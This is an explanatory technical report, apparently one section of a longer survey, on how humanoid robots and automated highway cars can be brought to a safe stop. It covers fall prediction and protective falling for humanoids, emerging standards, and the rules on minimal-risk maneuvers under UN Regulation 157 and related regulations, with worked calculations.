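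In simulation, the stopping controller succeeded in 96.4% of 179,650 attempts, starting from a wide range of human movements. It could recover from speeds of up to about 2 to 3 meters per second. When the decision rule rejected a stop, the robot fell deliberately instead. In a separate set of 16,161 simulated stops, 797 would have failed, and the rule rejected 766 of them. It also rejected 1,491 that would have succeeded, so avoiding 766 failed stops required 2,257 deliberate falls. Assuming a successful stop does no harm, the rule reduces total harm only if a failed stop does at least about three times as much harm as a damped fall. That could be true of a robot that crashes while running, but it's less obvious for one that stumbles while walking slowly.

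The researchers also ran 150 trials on a real G1, triggering the stop near the riskiest moment of five different movements. The robot failed one to three times in 30 attempts on each of the three easiest movements, and 28 times in 30 on the hardest. The paper gives conflicting figures for the second-hardest, reporting one failure in 30 in one place and a 50% failure rate in another. The researchers hadn't recorded the robot's posture, so they inferred the failures from the networks' own output. This is weaker evidence than a direct count of falls, although the pattern broadly matches the simulations.

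### Falling with less damage

*SafeFall* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combines a fall predictor with a controller trained to protect the robot as it falls. The predictor gives an average of 0.41 seconds' warning before impact. In the pendulum example, the robot would already be leaning by about 25° when the warning comes. This is probably too late to recover its balance, but it leaves time for the robot to turn its body and position its arms.

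The predictor wrongly classed 0.06% of stable states as falls. It makes 50 predictions a second, so independent errors at that rate would produce a false alarm about every 33 seconds. Real errors probably cluster around violent movements, and the team saw none in controlled push tests on the robot. But a false alarm makes a healthy robot drop to the floor, so the rate would have to be extremely low over thousands of hours of work. A predictor described in *Standing Tall* (2025) takes about 6 milliseconds per prediction on a real two-legged robot, but its false-alarm rate on the hardware is unknown because every alarm triggered the recovery controller.

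In more than 5,000 simulated falls, the average peak contact force was 1,279 newtons with Meng and colleagues' learned controller, 3,138 with damping alone, and 4,036 when the robot kept trying to walk. On a real G1, the team measured the peak impulse (force added up over time) across a tenth of a second. It was 286 newton-seconds with the learned controller and 367 with damping, a 22% reduction. They don't report how many falls this comparison included. The impulse fell by a similar 18% in simulation, so the hardware result supports the simulation on that measure but doesn't confirm the much larger reduction in peak force.

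The controller works only on flat or nearly flat ground. *Unified Perceptive Fall Safety for Humanoids* (2026) proposes using vision to soften falls on varied terrain and to help the robot stand up afterwards.

A more basic limitation is that these methods mainly protect the robot. In Meng and colleagues' training, a blow to the head or hands counted 1,000 times as much as one to the shins or shoulders, and one to the torso, thighs or elbows counted half as much. The robot therefore learned to brace itself with its elbows, which is sensible on an empty floor but could hurt anyone underneath. The controller receives no information about where people are. *Discovering Self-Protective Falling Policy for Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) has a similar aim, noting that people instinctively sacrifice their limbs to protect their heads, whereas a commercial robot with any broken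 part has to stop work for repairs.

Padding doesn't require predicting the fall. In *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) covered a 42-kilogram humanoid with a material that stays soft in normal use and stiffens on impact. In a bench test with a 5-kilogram weight dropped from 1 meter, a 12-millimeter layer reduced the peak force from 86.8 to 11.2 kilonewtons. They also repeatedly dropped separate joints from the same height. Unprotected joints damaged the concrete floor and failed after about 20 drops, while padded ones left no visible mark on it and still worked after more than 40.

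To decide where to put the pads, the team simulated 1,300 falls, including 400 after an electrical shutdown, and found that damage was concentrated on the sides of the body and near protruding joints. Padding is the only measure here that still works when the battery, computer and sensors have all failed, so it complements any of the active responses well. But the bench test doesn't establish that a padded humanoid can safely fall on someone, because it released only 49 joules, less than a tenth of the energy in the pendulum example, and measured the force on a sensor, not on a human body.

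### What makers have documented

Rainbow Robotics' *Emergency Stop Procedures* describes two ways to stop the company's four-legged robot, the RBQ. A button on its back puts all the joints into high damping. The legs then resist outside forces but no longer accept commands, and the robot may sink to the floor. An emergency button in the app cuts power to all the motors. The legs don't lock, so the robot can slide or roll on a slope, a staircase or a slippery floor. The company recommends checking the floor and the robot's posture before approaching, and assuming a stopping distance of up to about 1 meter on flat ground.

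Rainbow Robotics also warns against using the emergency stop routinely, because the robot loses controlled stability each time. To recover, the operator releases the button, restores the robot's standing posture and then finds the cause of the stop. Having the robot stand up on a faulty leg could make it fall again, so it would be safer to check for damage first.

Damping suits a quadruped because its four legs and low body let it settle fairly gently. A humanoid with damped joints still falls, though more slowly than a limp one. In some designs, damping works only if the drives still have power and a signal from each joint. Others can short-circuit the motor windings, which makes a permanent-magnet motor resist rotation without a battery, although this drag is harder to adjust and disappears when the joint stops moving.

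Agility Robotics is the American maker of the humanoid Digit. Melonee Wise, then its chief product officer, told a trade show in 2025 that humanoids lacked even a basic red-button emergency stop (Tech Briefs, 2025). She said that no humanoid was yet "cooperatively safe", meaning able to share a space with people while they work on different things. At the show, Digit moved totes inside a confined area, separated from people so that Agility didn't have to rely on a safe stop next to them. Wise also said that the methods used for wheeled warehouse robots don't carry over easily, because those robots stay safe by keeping away from things that a humanoid has to touch to do its job.

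Suppliers offer partial solutions. Synapticon's *Humanoid Robot Safety* describes a safety controller for up to 30 joints, built for an unnamed humanoid maker. The controller uses damping in the drives to guide an unavoidable fall, which the company calls "Safe Guided Falling". Synapticon gives no impact forces, number of trials or failure rates, so guided falling remains a proposal.

### Relying on a controller that may have failed

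Cutting a humanoid robot's power is likely to make it fall, even when nothing is wrong with the robot, which is the case for stopping it under power. In *Beyond the Collision*, an opinion article in Machine Design, Nathan Bivans of the safety company FORT Robotics argues that cutting power to a walking humanoid removes its ability to catch itself and may be more dangerous than the original hazard. Bivans proposes a range of responses, such as slowing down or changing course, and reserves a full stop for the worst cases.

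The objection to having the robot stand still instead of cutting its power is that somebody may press the button because the balance controller has failed. If the robot is thrashing its arms, a command to stand still goes to the same computer that is causing the problem, while a power cut works whatever the software is doing. In a Siemens reference design for ordinary machinery, two monitored switches that disconnect the power have a calculated dangerous-failure rate of 1.45 per billion hours. The Siemens study of the G1 found no equivalent figure for the robot's balance controller, which runs on ordinary commercial computer hardware.

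The Siemens engineers interrupted communication with a G1 twelve times, in four ways, and each time the robot came to a balanced standstill within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds. This is useful evidence that a lost signal needn't cause a fall. But the robot's battery, motors and balance controller were all working, so the tests so far don't settle the objection, which is about faults in those parts.

There is a similar disagreement over the prediction networks. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* claims that identifying more than 99% of unsafe states meets Safety Integrity Level 2 (SIL 2), a standard grade of reliability for safety functions. The later Siemens study, which shares three authors with it, says that such a network doesn't by itself support certification. The later study has the better case, because the 99% figure came from simulation, at a setting that also rejected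 38% of safe states. The figure also measures correct classifications, whereas a safety rating has to account for failures of the whole system, including its sensors and computer.

The choice depends on how often the controller is at fault. Suppose that a power cut always causes a fall with harm $H_f$. A powered stop causes no harm if the controller works, but leads to a runaway robot with harm $H_r$ in a fraction $q$ of cases. The powered stop is then better on average if

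$$q < \frac{H_f}{H_r}.$$

If a runaway robot does five times as much harm as a fall, a powered stop is the better choice as long as controller faults cause fewer than one in five stops. In a fenced cell, most stops probably happen because someone crosses a light curtain while the robot is working normally, which favors a powered stop. In a laboratory testing new control software, controller faults could cause a much larger share of stops, so cutting the power may be the better default.

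A design can also use both kinds of stop. The robot could try to stop and kneel under power, while a separate safety circuit cuts the power if the robot moves incorrectly or takes too long. This resembles the monitored category 1 stop of a robot arm. It limits how long a faulty controller can act, but the robot still falls when the controller fails. People therefore have to be clear of the robot whichever stop the designer chooses.

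### ISO 25785-1 and the IEEE study

ISO is writing the first international safety standard for robots that fall when their power is cut, ISO 25785-1. In June 2026, ISO listed it as a committee draft under consultation. *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026), by Novanta, a component maker that takes part in the work, says development began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which points to publication around mid-2028. After the committee agrees on a text, the draft still needs wider comment, voting and final approval.

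The draft covers industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability, however many legs, wheels or arms they have, in workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. It doesn't cover humanoids in homes, exoskeletons, or robots whose speed and direction are controlled solely by an operator. It also excludes loads such as molten metal, which would be dangerous in any fall. Part 1 covers the robot itself, and a planned second part will cover its integration into a workplace. According to Novanta, the group wants to define safety outcomes and let manufacturers choose how to reach them. The standard may therefore specify how safe a stop must be without specifying whether to keep the power on or cut it.

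The IEEE study group found only one safety standard that doesn't exclude legged machines, the American R15.08-1 for industrial mobile robots. That standard considers only tipping caused by a heavy or badly placed load. The usual safety ratings, based on dangerous failures per hour, suit a relay better than a balance controller, because a controller with no fault may keep a robot upright on a dry floor but let it fall on a wet one. Prather and Keller therefore want robotics engineers to analyze functional insufficiencies as well as faults, as engineers do in automated driving.

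The report also found no published standard test methods specifically for humanoids. It suggests testing robots as they stand while being pushed, walk over uneven ground, carry loads or fall on purpose, and measuring things such as the largest push they can withstand, their recovery time and the impact forces. Standards bodies could then set minimum scores for different workplaces. But the report concedes that nobody has shown that a robot that does well in such tests will also do well at real work. Prather's *The Future of Humanoid Standards* ranks stability as the top safety concern for humanoids and proposes that bodies such as ASTM and IEEE develop the measurements while ISO and others write the safety rules.

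China may set its own rules. On December 2, 2026, its industry ministry announced a consultation on plans for mandatory national standards for humanoids, including standards for mechanical and electrical safety (周 and 张, 2026, *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*, Xinhua news agency). These are plans to write standards, so they don't yet specify how a robot should stop.

### Leaving room to fall

Until there are accepted rules for stopping, keeping people at a distance is the most dependable protection. Prather and Keller illustrate this, without recommending specific dimensions, with a zone around the robot whose radius equals the robot's height, extended in the direction of travel. Without the extension, the circle covers about 8 square meters for a robot of average height.

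The zone has to be larger if the robot keeps moving until someone approaches. The Siemens engineers calculated a worst-case response time of about 1.1 seconds for their cell, most of it needed to stop the robot. The usual method for placing safeguards assumes a person walks at 1.6 meters per second, so someone could cover 1.76 meters in that time. A robot walking toward them at 1 meter per second could cover another 1.1 meters. Adding 1.63 meters for the robot's fall gives a distance of about 4.5 meters, before any allowance for sensor error or a load in the robot's hands. The Siemens cell measures only 3 by 1.5 meters, with a conveyor around most of it and a light curtain across the open side.

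This much separation takes up a lot of floor space, and it removes one of the main reasons for buying a humanoid, its ability to work in places built for people. The robot also has to stop whenever someone enters the zone. In a busy aisle it might hardly move, and it could lose its balance each time it stops.

An overhead tether allows people to come closer because it can catch the robot before it reaches the floor, but it has to be short. If the example robot drops 30 centimeters before the line tightens, and the line then stops it over 10 centimeters, the average force is four times the robot's weight, or about 2,700 newtons. The peak force will be higher, and the rail, the line and the attachment point on the robot have to withstand it. A suspended robot can still swing into someone, and the line can catch on shelves or equipment. The tether also confines the robot to the area under the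 rail, where an arm on a track could often do the same job.

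## A highway car that must stop itself: UN Regulation 157 and ISO 23793-1

Unlike a walking humanoid, a car can safely power off once it has stopped, because it won't fall over. But it can't keep people at a distance, because other traffic is approaching from behind. Suppose a car is driving itself at 130 kilometers per hour in the middle lane of a three-lane highway when the driver faints. Nothing in the car has failed, but the automated system can no longer rely on the driver to take over when it reaches its limits.

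UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets requirements for automated lane keeping systems (ALKS), which steer, accelerate and brake for long periods without driver input. UNECE, the UN's Economic Commission for Europe, hosts the forum that writes international vehicle rules. A driver may activate an ALKS only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The original version of the regulation limited the car to 60 kilometers per hour, which suits traffic jams. The version in force since January 2023 allows 130. The UN's treaty record lists 57 parties that apply the regulation, including the European Union, Japan and the United Kingdom, but not the United States or China.

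### From the request to standstill

The car first has to notice that the driver is unavailable. Its monitoring system looks for signs such as blinking or deliberate movements of the head and body, and needs at least two of them within the last 30 seconds. Otherwise it gives a warning. If the warning continues for 15 seconds, the car must ask the driver to take over, which the regulation calls a transition demand. At 130 kilometers per hour, the fastest sequence from that point looks like this:

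| Time since the request | What the car does | Distance since the request |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Shows a visual warning with a sound or vibration, and stops any film on its screens | 0 m |
| By 4 seconds | Escalates the warning and adds a vibration or a similar physical signal | 144 m |
| 10 seconds | Starts the minimal risk maneuver (MRM), turns on the hazard lights and brakes | 361 m |
| 19 seconds | Comes to a standstill | 524 m |

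The car must wait at least ten seconds before starting the maneuver, unless a severe fault has occurred. During the wait it keeps driving and may slow down, but it must not stop unless something such as an obstacle requires it. If the maker uses the longest intervals for monitoring the driver, the car could travel for just over a minute, and about 2.1 kilometers, between the driver's last sign of alertness and standstill. The system is still driving normally for most of that time.

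The timing of the request also depends on the reason for it. If the car knows in advance that it will have to hand over control, for example at its highway exit, it must ask early enough to stop before that point even if nobody responds. In this example, it must ask at least 524 meters ahead. For an unexpected event, such as roadworks or bad weather, it must ask as soon as it detects the event. The rules don't guarantee a full 19 seconds before the car reaches the roadworks, so it may still have to detect an obstacle and stop behind it as it would in normal driving.

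To interrupt the maneuver, a driver who wakes up must hold the steering wheel. The driver must also either steer, brake or accelerate firmly enough to override the system, or be paying attention as detected by the monitoring system. An unconscious driver whose foot slips onto the accelerator therefore doesn't switch the system off.

### Why the car brakes gently

During the maneuver, the car should aim to brake at no more than 4 meters per second squared. From 130 kilometers per hour, or 36.1 meters per second, the stopping time and distance are

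$$t = \frac{v}{a} = \frac{36.1}{4} \approx 9\ \text{s}, \qquad d = \frac{v^2}{2a} = \frac{36.1^2}{2\times 4} \approx 163\ \text{m}.$$

At 60 kilometers per hour, the car needs about 4 seconds and 35 meters.

Braking at 8 meters per second squared, which is near the limit for many cars on a dry road, would halve the stopping distance from 130 kilometers per hour to about 82 meters, but it would also make a rear-end collision more likely. Suppose the driver behind is traveling at the same speed, reacts after 1.5 seconds and then brakes at 4 meters per second squared. To avoid a collision, that driver needs a gap of 54 meters if the car in front also brakes at 4, and 136 meters if it brakes at 8, which is far more than many drivers leave.

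UNECE allows harder braking after a severe fault or for very short periods, for example to rouse the driver with a jolt. Any braking demand above 5 meters per second squared counts as an emergency maneuver, which is a separate response to an imminent collision. An obstacle ahead can therefore justify full braking even during a gentle MRM.

Once the car has stopped, the ALKS switches off. The hazard lights stay on until somebody turns them off by hand, and the car must not move away without manual input. Under the 2023 text, nobody can reactivate the system until a new engine start or run cycle. According to GlobalAutoRegs' tracking page *UN R157* (2025), a fourth supplement to this version revised the wording on the system's status after such a cycle. Italy's Ministry of Infrastructure and Transport (2025) gives the supplement's effective date as 11 January 2026.

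### When a fault shortens the wait

The 10-second wait still applies after most faults. If one radar sensor fails, the car must immediately ask the driver to take over, but it keeps driving on its remaining sensors while the driver responds. A single sensor failure counts as severe only when combined with something else that affects safe operation.

UNECE defines two groups of severe failures. The first covers very unlikely failures in the ALKS, such as the loss of an essential electronic control unit. The second covers failures in the rest of the vehicle that would also hamper a human driver, such as a loss of electrical power, a brake failure or a sudden loss of tire pressure. In either case the car may start the MRM at once. At 130 kilometers per hour, starting at once avoids 361 meters of driving with a seriously damaged system.

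The regulation allows the minimal-risk maneuver to start immediately but doesn't require it. The manufacturer must declare which failures will trigger an immediate start. This seems reasonable, since an alert driver may be able to handle a burst tire better than a system that has just lost part of its control over the car. The regulation also allows for the possibility that the ALKS may no longer meet its requirements after a severe failure, but the system must still aim to make a safe handover possible. If the driver is unconscious, a handover is useless, and the outcome depends on how much backup braking, steering and power the manufacturer has installed.

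### Three types of stop

Regulation 157 covers one kind of automated driving system, while ISO 23793-1, a voluntary standard published in July 2024, covers MRMs in light vehicles at Levels 3 to 5. The ISO standard covers the maneuver from start to finish and how to test it. It doesn't cover how the car detects a failure or decides to begin an MRM, because the industry has no agreed way of classifying the many possible triggers. A car could therefore meet the standard and still start its maneuver too late.

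The final draft that ISO put to a vote in May 2024 has a state diagram whose states include an active ADS, the minimal risk condition (MRC), "sustained standstill management" and manual driving. A separate state for standstill makes practical sense because a car that stops on a slope may at first rely on hydraulic pressure to hold its brakes on. If its electrical supply is failing, it needs something more lasting, such as a parking brake, before that pressure drops. The draft also has separate requirements for a human taking over during the maneuver and for resuming operation after an MRC.

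The standard divides MRMs into stops in a traffic lane and stops on the road shoulder. Part 1 sets requirements for the two simplest types, a straight stop and an in-lane stop. ISO registered Part 2, on the road-shoulder stop, as a new project in August 2024. The functions in this table follow from the movement that each type involves:

| Type of MRM | What must still work | Main danger at rest |
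|---|---|---|
| Type 1: straight stop | Brakes, plus forward sensing to avoid hitting something ahead; no lane tracking or active steering | On a bend, the car may end up across another lane or off the road |
| Type 2: in-lane stop | Brakes, forward sensing, steering, and either lane detection or a reliable stored path | Traffic from behind may hit the car |
| Type 3: road-shoulder stop | Everything needed for an in-lane stop, plus side and rear sensing and a way to find a free stretch of shoulder | Passing traffic may clip the car, or hit someone who gets out |

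A straight stop is much less suitable at high speed. If the road has a radius of curvature $r$, a car that brakes in a straight line over a distance $d$ drifts sideways from its lane by about

$$y \approx \frac{d^2}{2r}.$$

On a gentle highway curve with a radius of 1,000 meters, a car that needs 163 meters to stop would drift about 13 meters, more than three lane widths. From 60 kilometers per hour, it would drift only 0.6 meters and would probably stay in its lane. Losing the steering or all ability to detect the lane is therefore a serious failure on a highway, even if the brakes work.

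An in-lane stop keeps the car from drifting out of its lane. When the lane markings aren't visible, Regulation 157 requires the car to follow an appropriate path based on surrounding traffic and the road layout, so the lack of visible markings doesn't by itself justify braking in a straight line.

The ISO draft also covers changing from one type of MRM to another. For example, a car might begin a shoulder stop, lose its rear radar and have to stop in its lane instead. Stopping in the lane requires less equipment but usually leaves the car in a more dangerous place.

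### Reaching the shoulder

From the middle lane, the example car has to cross the slow lane to reach the shoulder. Regulation 157 allows an ALKS to operate above 60 kilometers per hour only if it can change lanes during an MRM. The car must therefore have the equipment to change lanes, although a fault may have disabled some of it. A system limited to 60 kilometers per hour may lack this ability and stop in its lane even when the shoulder is empty.

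The car signals each lane change with its indicators and turns its hazard lights off while signaling, because drivers behind can't easily read both at once. It normally waits at least 3 seconds after the MRM starts before beginning a lane change. It may begin sooner if, for example, the shoulder is about to end, or if the change is no riskier than an ordinary one.

The limits on disturbing other traffic are also looser during an MRM. In an ordinary lane change, the car shouldn't make an approaching vehicle brake harder than 3 meters per second squared, and must leave a gap equal to the distance the car travels in 1 second. In an MRM, it aims to keep that braking to no more than 3.7 meters per second squared, and a half-second gap is enough when it moves toward slower traffic or the shoulder. UNECE thus accepts some extra risk during the maneuver in return for a better place to stop.

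The car's speed makes a large difference here. Let $v$ be its speed and $\Delta v$ the amount by which an approaching vehicle in the next lane is faster. If the other driver starts braking 0.4 seconds after the car begins to cross the line, the distance the car needs behind it is

$$s = 0.4\,\Delta v + \frac{\Delta v^2}{2\times 3.7} + 0.5\,v.$$

The first term is the distance the other vehicle gains before braking, the second is what it gains while braking, and the third is the remaining gap. If the car's sensors detect nobody behind, the regulation tells it to assume that a vehicle is approaching just beyond their range, at 160 kilometers per hour or 30 above the speed limit, whichever is lower. On a road with a limit of 130, the assumed speed is 160. The car then needs these distances:

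| Speed of the car when it changes lanes | Clear distance needed behind |
|---|---|
| 130 km/h | 31 m |
| 80 km/h | 87 m |
| 40 km/h | 169 m |

A car that brakes before changing lanes may no longer be able to see far enough behind to cross safely. The car should usually stay close to the speed of traffic in the next lane until it has crossed, then do most of its braking. The regulation similarly says that the car should slow down before a lane change only where this lowers the risk, for instance by matching the speed of traffic in the next lane. While moving into a regular lane, it should brake at no more than 2 meters per second squared, unless it has to avoid a collision or would otherwise miss its stopping place.

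For the final move onto the shoulder, the assumption about unseen traffic is milder. An approaching vehicle is assumed to be traveling at 80 kilometers per hour or at 40 kilometers per hour above the car's own speed, whichever is lower. If the shoulder is too narrow, the car may stop on the lane marking. Part of it then remains in or next to moving traffic, so reaching the shoulder doesn't always remove the danger of a stop in the lane.

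### How long the car will stand there

Whether the shoulder is worth the extra maneuver depends on how long the car will be there. A simple model adds the risk $M$ of the maneuver to the risk that builds up at rest:

$$R = M + \lambda t,$$

where $\lambda$ is the risk per minute at rest and $t$ is the number of minutes. The following values are invented. Reaching the shoulder adds 2 units of risk compared with stopping in the lane. Once stopped, the car faces 0.5 units per minute in the lane and 0.05 on the shoulder. The two choices are equal when

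$$0.5t = 2 + 0.05t, \qquad t = \frac{2}{0.45} \approx 4.4\ \text{minutes}.$$

The shoulder is better for any wait longer than 4.4 minutes. The example car should head there, because an unconscious driver is unlikely to move it within that time and an ambulance or recovery truck will often take longer to arrive.

The wait can't be known in advance, but in this model the choice between lane and shoulder depends only on the average wait. Suppose that 80% of drivers who miss the request are asleep or distracted and drive away after 1 minute, while the other 20% need help and wait 30 minutes. The average wait is then 6.8 minutes, and the average risk is 3.4 units in the lane and about 2.3 on the shoulder. Stopping on the shoulder is therefore safer on average, even though the lane would have been safer for the 80% of stops that last only 1 minute.

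The threshold depends heavily on conditions. If the car has lost its rear sensors and the extra maneuver risk rises to 10 units, the threshold becomes 22 minutes, and stopping in the lane may be the better choice. If the car stops just beyond the crest of a hill, where drivers see it late, the risk in the lane might be 2 units per minute, and the threshold falls to about 1 minute. The risk per minute also changes during the stop and may be highest in the first few minutes, before a queue forms or a warning sign lights up, which would favor the shoulder even for short waits.

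Regulation 157 requires the car to stop in the area that offers the greatest reduction of risk achievable in the circumstances, which could be the shoulder, a refuge area, the slowest lane or the car's own lane. It doesn't require a calculation like the one above, set a fixed ranking of these places or limit how long the car may then stand there. Realistic values of $M$ and $\lambda$ for the calculation would have to come from crash records and tests with other road users, and they would differ between a quiet road at noon and a crowded one at night.

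### How the legal duties differ

UNECE lists the circumstances in Regulation 157 as traffic, the environment and system failures. Including system failures brings the duty close to what Smith, writing for the Stanford Center for Internet and Society, calls an attainable MRC, the best state the damaged system can reach. Requiring lane-change ability above 60 kilometers per hour partly corrects this, because a manufacturer cannot leave out the equipment and then treat its absence as a circumstance.

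The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the EU's own rules for vehicles that can drive without a human driver. It covers vehicles that work in a predefined area or on a fixed route, and automated valet parking. The ADS must perform an MRM when it reaches the boundary of its operational design domain or when a failure prevents it from driving. After a crash, it must aim to stop and reach an MRC. Passengers must also be able to request an MRM.

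The braking limit is again 4 meters per second squared, with an exception for severe failures, but the wording on the stopping place is stricter. The vehicle must stop in the "safest possible place", taking into account surrounding traffic and road infrastructure. This provision doesn't mention the limits of the ADS, so it is closer to Smith's stricter alternative, the *expected* MRC. Another clause weakens the contrast somewhat by requiring the vehicle to allow for any lost braking or steering performance. Even so, an approval authority could more easily use the EU text to ask why a vehicle stopped in a live lane when it could have had a backup sensor.

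The EU regulation is in force. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended it in March, mainly by adding requirements for valet parking, and left the general MRM rules unchanged. A small-series scheme still limits fully automated vehicles to 1,500 registrations of each type per year. The European Commission has begun to lift that limit, starting with valet parking.

The newest international rules, UN Regulation 185 and its parallel global technical regulation, are less specific about the stop itself. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) dates their adoption to 24 June 2026. Regulation 185 covers cars, buses, trucks and some light four-wheeled vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs. It isn't yet in force. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the countries concerned six months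 to object, and the regulation will take effect in late January 2027 unless more than one-fifth of them do.

The new rules distinguish systems that rely on a person to take over from systems that don't. If that person is missing or doesn't respond, the vehicle must reach a "mitigated risk condition" by itself, according to *The UN GTR for ADS* by the security company AUTOCRYPT. The fainting driver in the example would therefore trigger the same kind of response as under Regulation 157.

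Proposed guidance, summarized in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, says the rules specify when a vehicle must reach a minimal-risk condition, but not how it gets there or where it ends up. Under this guidance, the vehicle should be fully stopped with its parking brake on. Examples of acceptable end states in the guidance range from stopping in the lane to leaving the highway or driving to the nearest parking space. In the risk model above, the risk per minute could differ by a factor of ten or more between these outcomes.

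In April 2026, SAE International proposed stating more clearly that both kinds of system must aim for a safe location that complies with traffic rules when they leave their operational design domain (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS guidance and interpretation*, 2026). It also objected to draft wording that suggested a lower standard for one of them. Four days later, another paper listed by GlobalAutoRegs recommended leaving out the explanation of how the two kinds differ, because the experts hadn't fully explored the question.

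One argument for this openness is that a rule that always required stopping on the shoulder would be wrong on a bridge without one, or for a car that can't sense what is behind it. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) says that instead of a single performance figure, the rules use a "safety case", a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is safe enough. A manufacturer can use it to explain why its vehicle stops where it does. But two manufacturers could defend different stopping places on the same road, and the quality of the result will depend on how hard the authorities question them.

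Regulation 157 will probably remain in use alongside the new regulation. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* describes a proposed supplement that would exempt a lane keeping system from Regulation 157 once an authority has approved the system under the new regulation. Manufacturers could then choose between Regulation 157, which has a 10-second wait and a detailed lane-change procedure, and the new regulation, which is based mainly on a safety case.

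The United States doesn't belong to the 1958 agreement behind Regulations 157 and 185. As of November 2025, it relied on voluntary guidelines from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, according to Robotics & Automation News (2025). American regulators could use the text of the global technical regulation, but it would bind carmakers there only if the government wrote it into national rules. States have filled part of the gap. California's 2012 law on autonomous vehicles requires a car to alert its operator when the technology fails and to be capable of stopping completely if the operator can't take control, but the wording would allow a stop in the middle lane.

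## Planning a safe stop before a fault occurs

A car that has lost its sensors can't look for a place to stop, so to do better than braking blindly, it needs a stop it planned while they still worked. Pek and Althoff describe a way to do this in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*. The car always has a fallback that a program has already checked, and it accepts a new driving plan only if a safe fallback can follow it.

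### Keeping a checked stop ready

A trajectory is a path with a time attached to each point. An ordinary motion planner picks a comfortable trajectory by assuming that other road users will do whatever is most likely. Pek and Althoff put a safety layer between this planner and the controls, which repeats these steps several times a second:

1. For each vehicle and pedestrian nearby, compute the whole area it could legally occupy at each moment over the next few seconds. The program assumes, for example, that vehicles accelerate within set limits, don't reverse and don't enter lanes that run the other way. If a road user breaks one of these rules, the program drops that assumption for that road user.
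2. Find the last moment on the proposed trajectory at which the car could still avoid all these areas.
3. Plan a fallback from that point. If braking alone is enough, the fallback is a stop. Otherwise it's a swerve into the next lane or onto the shoulder. It must end in a state that can stay safe indefinitely, such as standing still in a suitable place.
4. Join the first part of the proposed trajectory to the fallback, and check that the car's own footprint never overlaps one of the predicted areas. The footprint includes a margin for steering and braking errors.
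5. If the combined trajectory passes, store it and begin to follow it. If it fails, reject the proposal and keep the trajectory from the previous cycle.
6. If no new proposal passes before the car reaches the point where the fallback begins, follow the fallback. Resume normal driving once a new proposal passes.

The safety argument is a proof by induction. The car starts at a standstill, which is safe. In each later cycle, it either gets a new checked trajectory or keeps the old one, which already ends safely. The argument doesn't depend on the quality of the proposals, so the planner can be a neural network that nobody fully understands. *SanDRA* (2025) applies a similar check to driving decisions made by a large language model. *AutoAgent0* (2026) brakes conservatively when it finds no acceptable trajectory, but unlike a checked trajectory, this braking isn't assured to end safely.

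The stored fallback already allows for everything that other road users may legally do, so the car can follow it without watching them. Pek, Koschi and Althoff, in *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, propose keeping the fallback in redundant memory, where it would survive a computer fault. They argue that the safety layer then needs no second computer. But some other device has to read the memory, track the car's position and operate the brakes and steering. The fallback also can't adapt, so if it ends in a live lane, the car stays there.

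### The goal in symbols

Zheng and colleagues express the aim of a fail-safe maneuver as a condition on the control policy $\pi$, the rule that turns the car's information into commands. A policy qualifies if there is a finite number $K$ such that

$$x_k \in \mathcal{X}_{\text{safe},\sigma}\ \text{ for } 0 \le k \le K, \qquad x_k \in \mathcal{X}_{\text{MRC},\sigma}\ \text{ for all } k \ge K,$$

while the car moves according to $x_{k+1} = f_\sigma(x_k, u_k)$ with $u_k \in \mathcal{U}$. The symbols have these meanings:

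- $k$ counts time steps from the start of the fallback, and $K$ is the step by which the car has reached a minimal risk condition (MRC).
- $x_k$ is the car's state at step $k$, including its position, direction and speed.
- $\sigma$ is the mode, which records what has failed.
- $\mathcal{X}_{\text{safe},\sigma}$ is the set of states that count as safe in that mode, for instance those without a collision.
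- $\mathcal{X}_{\text{MRC},\sigma}$ is the set of minimal-risk states, usually stopped ones. It lies inside the safe set.
- $u_k$ is the command that the policy gives at step $k$, and $\mathcal{U}$ is the set of possible commands.
- $f_\sigma$ describes how the car responds to a command with the fault present.

Using only its remaining capabilities, the car must reach a minimal-risk state in finite time without leaving the safe set, and then stay in that state. A steering failure changes $f_\sigma$, so a command that used to turn the car may now do nothing.

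The condition requires only that the car reach a safe state in finite time, which could be an hour. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues, 2026) adds a deadline by requiring the car to reach that state within the fault-tolerant time interval, roughly the time a fault can last before it leads to a hazardous event.

In another respect, the condition is stricter than ordinary usage because it treats every minimal-risk state as safe, whereas Stolte and colleagues allow for an MRC whose risk is still unacceptable. An engineer applying the formula must exclude such stops from $\mathcal{X}_{\text{MRC},\sigma}$ and may then find that no policy qualifies. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that research rarely connects these sets to regulators' definitions of an MRC.

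Some states have no safe outcome under any policy, such as when a car is already too close to a stopped truck to brake or swerve. Detecting a fault at that point is too late, so the car has to avoid such states while everything still works, which affects its everyday driving.

### Losing sensing with 40 meters of clear road

Suppose that a car loses all its sensing when it knows that the next 40 meters of road are clear. It takes 0.5 seconds to detect the loss and start braking, and then slows at 4 meters per second squared. From a speed $v$, with delay $t$ and deceleration $a$, it needs a distance of

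$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

At 15 meters per second, the car needs $7.5 + 28.1 \approx 36$ meters and stops in time. At 17 meters per second, it needs $8.5 + 36.1 \approx 45$ meters, so it is still moving at about 6 meters per second when it leaves the known stretch. The highest speed from which it can stop within that stretch is 16 meters per second, or 58 kilometers per hour. To keep this stop available, the planner has to hold the car at or below that speed even though nothing has failed.

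The limit depends on how well the fallback works:

| Fallback with 40 meters of clear road | Highest speed |
|---|---|
| 0.5 s delay, braking at 4 m/s² | 16.0 m/s |
| 1 s delay, braking at 4 m/s² | 14.3 m/s |
| 0.5 s delay, braking at 2 m/s² | 11.7 m/s |
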